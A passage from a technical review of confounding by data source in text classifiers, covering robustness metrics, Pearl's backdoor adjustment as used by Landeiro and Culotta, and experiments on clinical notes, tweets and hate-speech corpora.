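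By the same reasoning, subsampling should not change worst-group accuracy, apart from chance. A fixed classifier's accuracy on positive notes from A is the same whether the test set contains 20 of them or 60. Yet Tan and colleagues, who use worst-group accuracy instead of AUPRC, found that it was nearly linear in the logarithm of the test alpha, with a straight line accounting for 86%, 94% and 97% of the variation on their three datasets.

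Accuracy for each source as a whole would change with the source's mix of labels. If a classifier correctly labels 95% of a hospital's positive notes and 70% of its negative ones, its accuracy there is 90% when four in five notes are positive and 75% when one in five is positive. The results of Tan and colleagues are therefore hard to explain if their groups combine source and label, and it would be unwise to compare their scores directly with those from *WILDS*.

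### Three test beds

Much of the evidence about pooled text comes from three pairs of sources, which Ding describes in detail. The last column shows alpha before any subsampling, with the lower positive rate as the numerator.

| Task | Source | Documents | Positive | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | University of Washington | 2,528 | 41.1% | 0.48 |
| | MIMIC-III | 1,877 | 19.8% | |
| Hate speech | Texts written for a dataset | 41,144 | 46.1% | 0.24 |
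| | White supremacist forum | 10,703 | 11.2% | |
| Cognitive distortions | Text messages | 7,354 | 28.7% | 0.75 |
| | Audio diaries | 5,424 | 21.6% | |

The drug abuse notes make up the Social History Annotation Corpus (SHAC), which is also annotated for alcohol, tobacco, employment and living status. Ding and colleagues chose drug abuse because its rates differed most between the two sources.

An annotation team created the first hate speech set by writing texts that imitated real online content, then altering them over three further rounds to make new examples. The second consists of sentences posted on the forum Stormfront between 2002 and 2017. Ding gives its positive rate as 12.2%, but his counts (1,196 out of 10,703) give 11.2%.

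Cognitive distortions are unhelpful patterns of thinking, such as catastrophising or jumping to conclusions, that therapists can address. The text messages came from 37 people who exchanged them with clinicians during a trial. The other source is 511 recorded diaries by people who hear voices. The researchers had the recordings transcribed and split into short samples.

These pairs make the source unusually easy to recognise. Transcribed speech differs from text messages more than one hospital's notes usually differ from another's, so a classifier may rely on the source more here than in a typical hospital network. The distortion data also come from few people. If messages from the same person appear in both the training and test sets, a model can score higher by recognising the writer. Tan and colleagues' software prevents this by keeping all of a person's texts in one set.

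### What a flat line can hide

A flat slope alone does not make a classifier useful, because a model that assigns random scores has a slope of zero in the constrained version. Ding acknowledges this, so he also reports the best and worst cases.

The slope can also be near zero when performance changes a lot. Suppose a model has an AUPRC of 0.90 at a test alpha of 1 and 0.80 at both 0.2 and 5. The best straight line through these points is flat, even though the model loses 0.10 in either direction. Landeiro and Culotta's accuracy plots have this "umbrella" shape. They also calculate robustness as one divided by the standard deviation of performance across shifts, which would detect such a curve but would not show where the losses occur.

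The line can slope even if a classifier does not rely on the source. If positive notes from B are harder to recognise than those from A, AUPRC falls as they replace positive notes from A, even for a model that ignores hospital style. Testing both directions of shift and scoring each source separately would help to reveal this. Tan and colleagues tested only models trained in one direction, with a positive rate in one source four times that in the other, and recommend that others test both directions.

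The unconstrained version adds a further complication, because AUPRC changes with the overall positive rate. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write precision at a given threshold as

precision = 1 − P(Y = 0) × (false positive rate) / (share of notes flagged)

A classifier that flags 80% of positives and 10% of negatives has a precision of 84% when 40% of notes are positive, 80% when 34% are, and 47% when 10% are. It distinguishes positives from negatives equally well in all three cases. Even a source-blind classifier would therefore lose some AUPRC between the two-hospital training and deployment data, and the slope would make it wrongly appear to lack robustness.

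Fixing P(Y) removes this effect within an experiment, but slopes from experiments with different positive rates are still hard to compare. Ding and colleagues used an unadjusted logistic regression on Sentence-BERT embeddings of the SHAC notes and found slopes of −0.035, −0.044 and −0.028 when the overall positive rate was 20%, 48% and 72%, respectively.

Ding chose AUPRC because he considered it better at distinguishing models when positives are rare, a common claim that McDermott and colleagues dispute. The main alternative is AUROC, the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative. The 66% and 29% in the two-hospital example are based on AUROC. Swapping two adjacent notes that are in the wrong order raises AUROC by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more when they are near the top.

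Notes from a source with a high positive rate tend to rank near the top, so choosing models by AUPRC can favour that source. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with positive rates of 5% and 1%. Optimising AUPRC mainly helped the first group, and in the more realistic of two set-ups it worsened performance on the second. Results on real data were mixed when the groups had similar rates, but clearer when the rates were far apart. This is a drawback when measuring whether a model treats sources fairly, although AUPRC remains reasonable when someone will read only the highest-ranked notes.

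Small differences in AUPRC can also come from the software used to calculate it. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* reports that ten tools gave six different values, from 0.416 to 0.684, for the same classifier of blood cells. AUPRCs from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers calculated them in the same way.

### Simulated and natural shifts

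Subsampling keeps the language of each group fixed, so it cannot test for changes in how people write. The simulated shifts may also be larger than most real ones. When Landeiro and Culotta used shifts that arose over time in tweets by members of the US Congress, the correlation difference ranged only from −0.1 to 0.4.

Tests on data from new sites include changes in language or equipment, which makes the cause of a drop in performance harder to identify. In medical imaging, for example, *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* tested a classifier on a collection that included smartphone photographs and had a different mix of diagnoses. Balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across diagnoses, fell by 14.6 percentage points, while AUROC, which measures how well the classifier ranks cases, fell by only 0.046. The researchers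 attributed the losses to the combined changes rather than to the camera alone.

*Supervised vs. adversarially pre-trained pseudo-label generators for semi-supervised breast cancer patch classification* reports that AUROC fell by 0.107 and 0.080 for two training strategies at an unseen institution, where the scanner, staining and annotation rules were all different. The test included only 22 patients, too few to tell which strategy was more robust.

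Another approach examines the model's internal representations. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) checks whether images that a model represents similarly share a cancer type or only a medical centre. The medical centre substantially influenced the representations in every model it tested. This approach avoids simulating a shift, but it does not show how much a particular change in label rates would reduce performance.

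A natural test for text could use a precaution from Lee and colleagues, who kept only each heart surgery patient's first operation so that no patient appeared at two sites. Unlike their test, a test of confounding by provenance would have to train on several hospitals and then collect newly labelled notes from the same hospitals later. Researchers could subsample the original held-out notes to match the label rates and hospital shares of the new notes. Any remaining performance gap between the two sets, beyond chance, would come from changes in the notes or in how people labelled them.

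## How does backdoor adjustment work?

Backdoor adjustment keeps every training document and adds the document's source as an input. The classifier can then attribute differences in label rates to the source itself rather than to the words that reveal it. To classify a new document, the method predicts the label once for each possible source and averages the predictions. Landeiro and Culotta adapted the idea from causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016). As far as they knew, nobody had used it before to make text classifiers more robust.

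### The formula and the algorithm

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the theory behind the following formula, which estimates the effect of X on Y when nobody can run an experiment:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z)

The notation do(x) means setting X to the value x, rather than observing it. In the earlier example about kidney disease and death, Z is age. The formula takes the death rate of people with kidney disease at each age and averages these rates, weighted by the age distribution of the whole population. A plain average over the patients would weight the rates by the patients' own ages, and so would attribute to the disease some deaths that are due to old age.

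The formula is valid only if Z meets Pearl's back-door criterion. X must not influence Z, and Z must block every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X. In the three-arrow diagram, the path from the text back to the source and on to the label is such a back-door path, and holding the source fixed blocks it.

Landeiro and Culotta turn the formula into an algorithm, which looks like this for two hospitals:

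1. Append two source features to each training note. The first equals v for a note from A and 0 otherwise, and the second equals v for a note from B and 0 otherwise. The default is v = 1.
2. Fit a logistic regression to the words and source features together, with an L2 penalty. This penalty subtracts a multiple of the sum of squared weights from the training objective, which keeps the weights small.
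3. Record P(z), the share of training notes from each hospital.
4. For a new note, compute the probability of a positive label twice, once with A's source feature switched on and once with B's.
5. Average the two probabilities, using P(z) as the weights.

For the note whose medical content triples the odds of a positive label, step 4 gives a probability of 0.25 under hospital A and 0.75 under hospital B. Hospital A supplied 25% of the training notes and B supplied 75%, so the weighted average is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625.

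The prediction does not use the new note's actual source. Landeiro and Culotta intended the method for variables that nobody records at prediction time, such as a Twitter user's gender. A hospital usually knows each note's source, but using only the true source's indicator would give the source-aware model again, which fails when the sources' label rates swap.

### Why the average uses P(z)

Probability theory already has a rule for averaging over an unknown source, and it uses different weights:

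P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z | x)

Here P(z | x) is the probability of each source given the text. If the header's presence or absence reveals the hospital, that hospital gets all the weight, and the answer is again 0.25 for A or 0.75 for B. If nothing in the style reveals the hospital, the medical content still makes B a little more likely (83% rather than 75%), because B has more positive notes, and the answer is 0.67, the same as the source-blind model's. Backdoor adjustment gives 0.625 in all three cases, provided the header has no weight of its own.

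Landeiro and Culotta also tested a rival method they call "sum out". It trains one classifier to predict the label and the source together, then adds up the probabilities of the pairs that share a label. They blame its weak results on the difficulty of learning a joint model from limited data. A more basic problem is that the sum estimates P(y | x), just as an ordinary classifier does, so even with unlimited data it would still use clues about the source to predict the label.

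If the source is hidden, the correct probability for the training data is 0.67. The figure of 0.625 would be correct in a population where the text gave no information about the source and P(y | x, z) was the same as in training. Swapping the label rates changes P(y | x, z), so backdoor adjustment doesn't calculate the correct probability for the new mix. At best, it produces a score that no longer depends on the source, which limits the damage from a change in label rates.

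Landeiro and Culotta reject a causal reading of the result, because using a word does not cause a person to belong to a category. The causal quantity, P(y | do(x)), would be useless for classifying the drug abuse notes. Deleting "heroin" from a note doesn't change the patient's history, so P(y | do(x)) would equal the overall positive rate for every text. They use Pearl's formula only to make predictions, and its value depends on how well the resulting classifier performs under shift.

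### What the source feature does to the other weights

In their 2018 paper, Landeiro and Culotta motivate the method with a standard result about linear regression, called omitted variable bias. Suppose the label depends on a word x and the source z:

y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z + error

Suppose also that the word and the source are related by z = δ₀ + δ₁x + error. Leaving the source out of the regression changes the weight on the word from β₁ to β₁ + β₂δ₁. The bias, β₂δ₁, is the product of the source's link to the label and its link to the word, so it disappears if either link is zero.

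For example, suppose a stylistic phrase appears in 80% of B's notes and 20% of A's, whatever the label. In the two-hospital training data, the positive rate is 40 percentage points higher at B, so β₂ is 0.4. About 92% of notes with the phrase come from B, compared with 43% of notes without it, so δ₁ is 0.49. The product is about 0.2, so a regression that omits the source treats the phrase as raising the probability of drug abuse by about 20 points, although the phrase does not help predict drug abuse once the hospital is known.

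The bias can even reverse the sign of a word's weight. Suppose "needle" appears in 60% of positive and 40% of negative notes at A, and in 15% of positive and 10% of negative notes at B. The word is a sign of drug abuse at both hospitals, but in the pooled notes it appears in 57 of the 320 positives (18%) and 102 of the 480 negatives (21%), because most negatives with the word come from A. A classifier that used only this word would give it a negative weight. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. Adding the source to the model restores the positive weight.

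Landeiro and Culotta use weight undertraining to explain how two extra features can matter among thousands of words. Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum (2005) describe this problem in *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning*. During training, a few very informative features can leave many weaker ones with weights that are too small. For example, an early self-driving system trained on roads with a prominent ditch alongside relied too heavily on the ditch and performed poorly on roads without one. Sutton and colleagues tried to prevent undertraining by fitting separate models to subsets of the features and combining the models.

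Landeiro and Culotta deliberately add the source as a feature during training so that the classifier puts less weight on other features. The words that lose weight should mostly be those that stand in for the source, which is gender in their Twitter data. When 90% of the New Yorkers in the training set were men, the weights on words such as "makeup" and "bestie" moved close to zero, while those on place words such as "brooklyn" shrank only a little.

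### How v controls the strength

The L2 penalty applies to a feature's weight, but predictions depend on the weight multiplied by the feature's value. To add 2 to the log-odds, a source feature with v = 1 needs a weight of 2, whose square is 4. With v = 10, it needs a weight of only 0.2, whose square is 0.04. Raising v from 1 to 10 therefore has the same effect as dividing the penalty on the source feature's weight by 100, so the model incurs a smaller penalty by using the source feature than by using words that reveal the source.

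The size of the effect follows from a short calculation, which is not in Landeiro and Culotta's papers. Suppose m words each appear in every note from B and in none from A. The words and the two source features can all express the same difference between the hospitals, so training picks the split with the smallest sum of squared weights. The words' share of the difference is then

m / (m + 2v²)

| Words that reveal the source perfectly | Share left in the words, v = 1 | v = 10 | v = 100 |
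|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 98% | 33% | 0.5% |

With a single header, the default v of 1 cuts the header's weight from about 2.2 to 0.7, if the model still matches both hospitals' label rates. With a hundred such cues, the default has almost no effect. Real cues are imperfect and overlap in complicated ways, but the calculation suggests that corpora with very different styles need a larger v than corpora that are hard to tell apart.

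If v is very large, the source weights are effectively unpenalized. Training then sets the word weights using only differences among notes from the same hospital. The header gets no weight because it is the same in all of a hospital's notes, but "heroin" still gets weight to the extent that it helps predict the label within a hospital.

All this depends on leaving the features on their original scales. Many developers standardise features before fitting a logistic regression, rescaling each one to the same spread, which would cancel v. Landeiro and Culotta don't standardise theirs, which is usual for word-presence vectors because standardising would remove the zeros that make them compact to store.

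To choose v without any data from deployment, Landeiro and Culotta simulate shifts inside the training set. They subsample it into many pairs of tuning and validation sets, with biases from 0.1 to 0.9 in each. For each candidate v (1, 10, 100 and 1,000 by default), they fit a model to every tuning set and calculate its F1 score on the matching validation set. They then pick the v with the highest value of

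mean F1 − (1/k) × standard deviation of F1

The standard deviation measures how much F1 varies between shifts, and the user sets k, which is 1 by default. Suppose v = 1 has a mean F1 of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while v = 10 has 0.83 and 0.03. With k = 1, the results are 0.79 and 0.80, so the rule picks v = 10. With k = 4, they are about 0.828 and 0.823, so it picks v = 1. A small k therefore suits a developer who expects a large shift. On the Twitter task, the selected v ranged from 5 for a large k to 50 for a k near zero.

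The rule gives equal weight to every simulated shift, including complete reversals. Someone who expects only mild shifts could simulate a narrower range, which would probably favour a smaller v.

### Averaging does not change the ranking

The averaging in steps 4 and 5 does not change how logistic regression ranks the notes, even though it is what the formula describes. This is an inference from the form of the model, not a result that Landeiro and Culotta state.

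In their model, the log-odds of a positive label are the sum of a text score s(x), which is the same whatever the source, and a number t_z for each source. The averaged prediction is

p(x) = Σ_z P(z) × 1 / (1 + e^−(s(x) + t_z))

Every term in the sum rises when s(x) rises, and the weights P(z) are the same for every note, so a note with a higher text score than another also has a higher averaged probability, whatever the values of P(z) and t_z. The table shows this for three kinds of medical content, first with the training shares and then with A making up 60% of the notes.

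| Effect of content on the odds | Probability under A | Under B | Average, A 25% of notes | Average, A 60% of notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Multiplies by 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.45 |
| Multiplies by 10 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

The notes have the same order in the last two columns. AUPRC and AUROC depend only on that order, so the averaging can't improve either one. A developer who wants only a ranking could skip steps 3 to 5 and sort the notes by s(x). If backdoor adjustment raises AUPRC or flattens the robustness slope, it must be because the source features changed the word weights during training.

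P(z) does affect the probabilities, so it can change decisions that use a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the note in the middle row counts as positive under the first set of shares and negative under the second. The averaging can therefore change accuracy and F1, which Landeiro and Culotta report, but not AUPRC.

Ordinary averaging with P(z | x) does change the order, because the weights differ from note to note. A note from B with neutral content would get 0.50 and rank above a note from A with content that triples the odds, which would get 0.25. Backdoor adjustment reverses this order, giving the note from B 0.40 and the note from A 0.625.

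### What the method needs

Each training document needs a recorded source, but deployment documents do not. Each source should also contain both labels. In the dementia study, however, all the Wisconsin transcripts came from healthy speakers. With a strong source feature, setting the source to Wisconsin would push the predicted probability of dementia near zero for any transcript. The average across sources could then not exceed ADReSS's share of the transcripts, about 11%, so a threshold of 50% would flag nobody. The ranking of transcripts could still be useful, because the word weights would come from the ADReSS transcripts, which contain both labels.

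The problem is worse if the source and the label coincide completely. Landeiro and Culotta tried to predict the party of Canadian politicians from their speeches, with membership of the governing party as Z. In their first training set, every Liberal belonged to the governing party and every Conservative to the opposition. A strong source feature could then account for everything that distinguishes the parties, including real differences in political language, and it would be impossible to tell from those speeches which differences would last after a change of government.

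The algorithm also assumes that a word has the same effect at every source, because the logistic regression has only one weight per word. Suppose clinicians at A write "illicit" mainly about patients who use drugs, while B's template prints the word in every note. A's notes will make the weight on "illicit" positive. In training, a lower source weight for B can offset what the template adds to the score of each of B's notes. Averaging over sources removes this offset, so B's notes all rank too high compared with A's. A model could learn a separate weight for each word at each source, but it would have fewer notes to learn each weight from. The ranking argument would also no longer apply, because each note would not have a single text score.

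Backdoor adjustment also has difficulty with texts that completely reveal their source. To classify a note with B's header, step 4 needs the probability of a positive label for the same note from A, but the training data contain no notes from A with that header. The model can estimate this probability only by assuming that its weights add up in the same way for combinations it has never seen. The training data don't determine how much of the difference between the hospitals to attribute to the header and how much to the source feature, so the estimate depends on the penalty and on v. Landeiro and Culotta note that any classifier that predicts labels from features could replace logistic regression. But it is less clear that adding one input to a large neural network would displace the source cues that its features already contain.

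Adjustment can also do harm if the variable hardly affects the text, because δ₁ is then close to zero, leaving little bias to remove, and the extra feature can lead to overfitting. Landeiro and Culotta saw a small loss of this kind when they adjusted for the gender of Yelp reviewers, since men's and women's reviews are similar. They suggest adjusting only for variables that clearly influence the text, or setting v according to how well a classifier can predict the variable from the text.

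### Several confounders

A classifier may need to adjust for variables besides the hospital, for example if discharge summaries and clinic letters also have different positive rates. Each variable then gets its own source features, with its own v if necessary, and the classifier averages its predictions over all combinations of the variables' values. Landeiro and Culotta describe three ways to estimate how common each combination is.

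The simplest way to weight each combination of variables is to count how often it occurs in the training data, but ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, and many will never occur. The second way avoids this problem by assuming that the variables are independent and multiplying their separate shares. If source A supplies 25% of the notes and 40% of all notes are discharge summaries, this method gives discharge summaries from A a weight of 10%, even if A sends none. The third way is a compromise that models the variables in pairs. By the ranking argument, the choice of method affects the probabilities but not the order of the notes, as long as the model adds up the effects of the words and the variables.

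### When nobody recorded the source

Sometimes the source is missing, for instance because someone merged several collections without recording where each document came from. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, assume that the sources are known for a separate set of documents. They train a classifier on that set to predict the source, and use its predictions in place of the missing records.

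Errors in these predictions weaken the adjustment. If some of B's notes are predicted to come from A, the label rates recorded for A and B are closer together than the true rates. The classifier then gives the source feature a smaller weight, which statisticians call attenuation bias, and relies more on words that hint at the source.

One remedy is to drop training documents whose predicted source is uncertain. This makes the remaining source predictions more accurate, but it can discard a lot of data. In one of Landeiro and Culotta's tests, a confidence threshold of 90% left only about half the documents.

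Their other remedy, correlation matching, keeps all the documents. It first estimates the true correlation r between label and source from the observed correlation r′:

r = r′ × √(1 + V_e / V_z)

V_e is the variance of the source classifier's errors, measured by cross-validation on the separate set. V_z is the variance of the true source, estimated by subtracting V_e from the variance of the predicted source. If the classifier assigns half the notes to each source and is wrong 20% of the time, V_e is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and V_z is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. The factor is 1.67, so an observed correlation of 0.3 implies a true correlation of 0.5.

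The algorithm then changes some of the predicted sources until their correlation with the label is close to this estimate. If the correlation is too low, it can change a positive note's predicted source from A to B. The aim is to change the predictions most likely to be wrong, but the published steps start with the most confident predictions, which seems to be the wrong order for that aim. Backdoor adjustment then proceeds as usual with the revised sources.

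The correction becomes unstable when the source classifier is poor. In the balanced case the factor simplifies to 1 / (1 − 2e), where e is the error rate, so it is 5 at an error rate of 40% and infinite at 50%. When the factor is large, a small mistake in estimating e causes a large mistake in r. This fits Landeiro and Culotta's finding that correlation matching helped only when the source classifier's F1 score was above about 0.65. The formula also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the label, which would be false if the classifier recognised a hospital's style more easily in its positive notes.

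Both remedies require the developer to know which variable to look for. *Discovering and Controlling for Latent Confounds in Text Classification* (Landeiro, Tran and Culotta, 2019) removes that requirement by using a neural topic model to find topics that differ between the training and test texts. It treats these topics as possible confounders and uses adversarial training instead of backdoor adjustment, penalising the model when the confounder can be predicted from its internal representation.

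## How well does backdoor adjustment hold up?

In 2016, Landeiro and Culotta tested backdoor adjustment by predicting whether Twitter users lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. They collected geotagged tweets over four days in June 2015, inferred gender from first names using US census data, and downloaded up to 3,200 tweets per person. They kept 6,000 users, with equal numbers of men and women from each city, and turned each person's tweets into a word-presence vector with about 22,000 entries.

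They varied the share of New Yorkers among the men from 10% to 90% in both the training and test sets, and averaged accuracy over five random splits for each pair of shares. They compared plain logistic regression with default adjustment (v = 1) and strong adjustment (v = 10), where a larger v lets the gender feature account for more of the link with the city. They also tried three other methods. "Sum out" predicts city and gender together. Subsampling discards training users until all four combinations of city and gender are the same size. Matching pairs people of the same gender from different cities and trains a classifier to tell the two apart.

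### Twitter users and film reviews

Strong adjustment and subsampling did best when the correlation between gender and city differed by at least 0.6 between training and test. Landeiro and Culotta report that both were about 20 points more accurate than plain logistic regression and matching, and up to 30 points more accurate than sum out. In one setting, accuracy rose from 60% to 81%. Half the users live in each city, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy, and 60% is only slightly better.

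With no shift, strong adjustment was at most about 2 points less accurate than the best method. If the only possibilities were no shift, where strong adjustment loses 2 points, and a large shift, where it gains 20, it would increase accuracy on average whenever the chance of a large shift exceeded about 9%.

Under large shifts, the default setting was about 15 points less accurate than strong adjustment and only about 5 points more accurate than plain logistic regression. One would expect this if many words are correlated with gender. In the tests with the largest shifts, accuracy was low for any v below 0.1 and levelled off about 15 points higher from v = 10.

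Matching's poor result is surprising because both people in each pair have the same gender, so words that only indicate gender should not help the classifier tell them apart.

The second task was to predict whether a film review was positive, with the horror genre as the confounder. The data contained 50,000 reviews from the film website IMDb. Adjustment was again the most robust method, but the differences were smaller. Landeiro and Culotta attribute this to the small number of horror films, about 18% of the total, which limits the genre's confounding effect.

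Subsampling was about ten points less accurate than the other methods on this task. Only 5% of the positive reviews were about horror films. If half of the 50,000 reviews are positive, there are 1,250 positive horror reviews, so a set with four equal groups can hold at most 5,000 reviews. This limit falls further after researchers set aside test reviews and create a link between genre and sentiment.

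Landeiro and Culotta ran 32 significance tests across the two tasks, one at each size of shift. Strong adjustment was significantly better than plain logistic regression in 19 cases and significantly worse in 8, with no significant difference in the other 5. When the training and test data were similar, it tended to do significantly worse or show no significant difference. These counts weight extreme and mild shifts equally, so they don't estimate how often adjustment would help in practice. The random splits also reuse the same people and reviews, which probably makes the differences look more certain than they are.

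### What happened to the word weights

The classifier's weights help explain the gains on Twitter. Adjustment moved the weights on gender words such as "makeup" close to zero, more so at v = 10 than at v = 1. These weights were already small without adjustment, but a classifier adds up thousands of weights, so many small ones can still change its prediction.

Landeiro and Culotta also counted words that show Simpson's paradox. These words indicate one city in a model fitted to everyone, but the other city in separate models for men and for women. As the link between gender and city became extreme, the percentage of such words rose quickly with plain logistic regression but stayed roughly constant with strong adjustment. Adjustment can therefore correct the sign of a useful word's weight as well as shrink the weights of misleading words.

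The percentage also rose with subsampling, even though subsampling removes the link between gender and city. A likely reason is that many weakly informative words get a weight with the wrong sign by chance when there are so few training users. When 90% of the men and 10% of the women are New Yorkers, subsampling to equalize the four gender-city groups keeps only a fifth of the users.

### Shifts that nobody created

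Landeiro and Culotta also used two datasets in which the link changed over time.

The first dataset contains the Canadian parliamentary speeches, with party as the label and membership of the governing party as the confounder. The Liberals governed during the 36th Parliament and the Conservatives during the 39th, so the link between label and confounder reversed completely. The researchers trained on the whole 36th Parliament, added politicians from the 39th to the training data a few at a time, and tested on others from the 39th.

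With only five new politicians, subsampling was 5 to 15 points more accurate than the other methods. Subsampling needs equal numbers of governing Liberals, opposition Liberals, governing Conservatives and opposition Conservatives. With five new politicians, the smaller of the two new groups has at most two members, so subsampling could have used no more than eight people. Its higher accuracy with so little training data suggests that the old speeches were seriously misleading.

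Adjustment overtook subsampling once the training set included 58 new politicians. By then, it had enough Liberals in opposition and Conservatives in government for the model to separate party language from the language of governing. At the end, with nearly 200 new politicians, strong adjustment and sum out were about 1 point ahead of subsampling. Plain logistic regression learned more slowly but eventually matched subsampling.

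The second dataset contained 977,000 tweets by 520 members of the US Congress. The task was to predict each member's party. The confounder was whether a tweet was about healthcare, which the researchers identified with a list of keywords. They trained on four-week periods in late 2013 and tested on four-week periods between January 2014 and August 2016. No member appeared in both the training and test sets of the same experiment, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising individual writers.

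The plain model's F1 score was 0.785 when the correlation between party and topic was the same in both periods, and 0.64 when the correlation had changed by 0.4. Strong adjustment scored about the same as the plain model without a shift and about 8 points higher at the largest shift, avoiding a little over half of the loss. The rest of the loss might come from incomplete adjustment, or from changes in political language that adjusting for one topic cannot address. Across all the periods, adjustment typically improved scores only slightly, but the adjusted model's scores varied less.

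### Clinical notes from two hospitals

In a 2023 study, which Ding reprints in his dissertation, he and his colleagues applied backdoor adjustment to the Washington and MIMIC hospital notes. In the training data, they set the positive rate for drug abuse to 50% at Washington and 20% in MIMIC, close to the rates in the full corpus. This made the training alpha, the MIMIC rate divided by the Washington rate, 0.4. They ran each of the 1,287 feasible combinations of MIMIC share and test alpha five times, with different random draws of notes. The main results use v = 10.

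| Features | Effect of adjustment on AUPRC, test alpha below 0.4 | Effect at high test alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Word presence | −0.01 to −0.02 | +0.02 to +0.04 |
| Sentence-BERT | −0.01 to −0.02 | +0.04 to +0.06 |

With word-presence vectors and MIMIC shares of 30%, 50% and 60%, the plain model's AUPRC ranged from 0.87 to 0.95 and the adjusted model's from 0.90 to 0.94. Even the plain model's worst result was fairly good, whereas large shifts on Twitter removed most of its predictive ability. This is probably because notes often state drug use outright, while few tweets name the writer's city.

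Whether adjustment helps depends on the direction of the shift. The table below shows this for an even split between the two sources, with the overall positive rate fixed at 35%. The last column gives the AUROC of a score that uses only the source, ranking every Washington note above every MIMIC note.

| Test alpha | Positive at Washington | Positive in MIMIC | AUROC of source alone |
|---|---|---|---|
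| 0.2 | 58% | 12% | 76% |
| 0.4 (as in training) | 50% | 20% | 66% |
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 20% | 50% | 34% |
| 10 | 6% | 64% | 19% |

Below 0.4, the training link between Washington and drug abuse grows stronger. Washington-style language becomes a better predictor of drug abuse, which helps the plain model because it uses that language. The adjusted model largely ignores it, so it loses 0.01 to 0.02. Between 0.4 and 1, the link weakens, and the plain model gives that language too much weight. Above 1, the link reverses, so the plain model ranks the wrong notes higher, and the adjusted model does better because it largely ignores the language.

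Ding and his colleagues tested one side of this range much more thoroughly than the other. Of their 201 evenly spaced test alphas, only eight are below 0.4, while 180 are above 1. An average over the settings would therefore mostly reflect reversed links, where adjustment does best. Ding acknowledges the uneven coverage and that they used only one pair of training rates.

If a hospital network stopped hand-picking notes at one site, the link between site and label might weaken without reversing. Adjustment would then probably help less than it does at high alpha. If the hospital with more positives opened an addiction clinic, the link would grow stronger and adjustment would slightly hurt performance.

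Two slips in the study could confuse anyone trying to repeat it. The text explains P(z = MIMIC) = 0.2 as a mix of 20% Washington notes and 80% MIMIC notes, but the notation means the opposite. The formula for P(z) also has the wrong index:

P(z = c) = (number of training notes with yᵢ = c) / (number of training notes)

The printed formula counts labels when it should count notes whose source zᵢ is c, so the method would weight the two hospitals by the shares of negative and positive notes. The misprint cannot explain the AUPRC results, even if the researchers' code contained it, because these weights do not affect the ranking. Accuracy at a fixed threshold could change, but the study does not report it.

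### Words or embeddings

At high alpha, adjustment helped Sentence-BERT embeddings more than word-presence vectors, but the embeddings had also lost more performance without it. With equal shares from the two hospitals, the adjusted model's AUPRC ranged from 0.87 to 0.93 with embeddings and from 0.90 to 0.94 with word-presence vectors. Setting v to 1 or 100 gave similar results to v = 10, but with more variation between random draws.

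In a follow-up study published in December 2023, Ding and colleagues compared the two kinds of feature on smaller samples of clinical notes (800 for training and 200 for testing) and on hate speech (4,000 and 1,000). This time they spaced the test alphas evenly on a logarithmic scale. The table shows robustness slopes for models trained at an alpha of 0.33.

| Task | Overall positive rate | Words, plain | Words, adjusted | Sentence-BERT, plain | Sentence-BERT, adjusted |
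|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 20% | −0.016 | 0.009 | −0.035 | −0.005 |
| | 48% | −0.024 | −0.001 | −0.044 | −0.012 |
| | 72% | −0.016 | 0.002 | −0.028 | −0.007 |
| Hate speech | 36% | −0.044 | −0.001 | −0.039 | −0.011 |
| | 44% | −0.041 | −0.002 | −0.040 | −0.013 |
| | 52% | −0.024 | −0.008 | −0.020 | −0.009 |

Adjustment brought every slope closer to zero, removing between 55% and 86% of the slope with Sentence-BERT and usually even more with the word model. However, the adjusted word model's AUPRC fell noticeably on hate speech, and its scores were generally below those of the embedding models. The lines for hate speech are therefore almost flat partly because the classifier lost some of its best results. Adjustment also reduced most slopes for embeddings from Llama 2, a 2023 language model.

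When they trained at an alpha of 3 instead, most slopes became positive. This is a useful check because a plain model that relies on the source should do better as the test alpha moves toward and then past the training value, whether that value is above or below 1.

It is unclear why embeddings keep more of their slope. Ding and colleagues suggest that logistic regression may not be flexible enough for features that depend so heavily on context. They also note that the embeddings have different lengths and that v = 10 may not suit them all. Another possibility is that a single number in an embedding can reflect both drug use and a hospital's style, so training can't reduce the weight on one without reducing it on the other. This problem doesn't arise for "heroin" and a hospital's header in a word-presence vector, because they are separate entries with their own weights.

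### When the source records are wrong

Landeiro and Culotta tested the effect of wrong records by changing some of the recorded genders in the Twitter data. They trained on data with a strong link between gender and city and tested on data with a weak one. Adjustment raised F1 from 0.78 to 0.82 with the original records, but lost much of this gain as the share of wrong records was increased to 45%.

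Attenuation bias can explain this. Suppose two sources supply equal numbers of documents, with positive rates of 90% and 10%. If 10% of each source's documents are recorded as coming from the other, the rates appear to be 82% and 18%. If 25% are, the rates appear to be 70% and 30%, and the difference between them is half its real size.

Even the original Twitter records were imperfect, because the researchers had guessed gender from first names. The 4-point gain may therefore understate what adjustment could achieve with accurate records. Hospitals usually know where a note came from, so random errors should be rarer in their records. But a record could still be misleading if it lists the hospital that stored a note rather than the one where it was written.

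### Adjusting for the wrong variable

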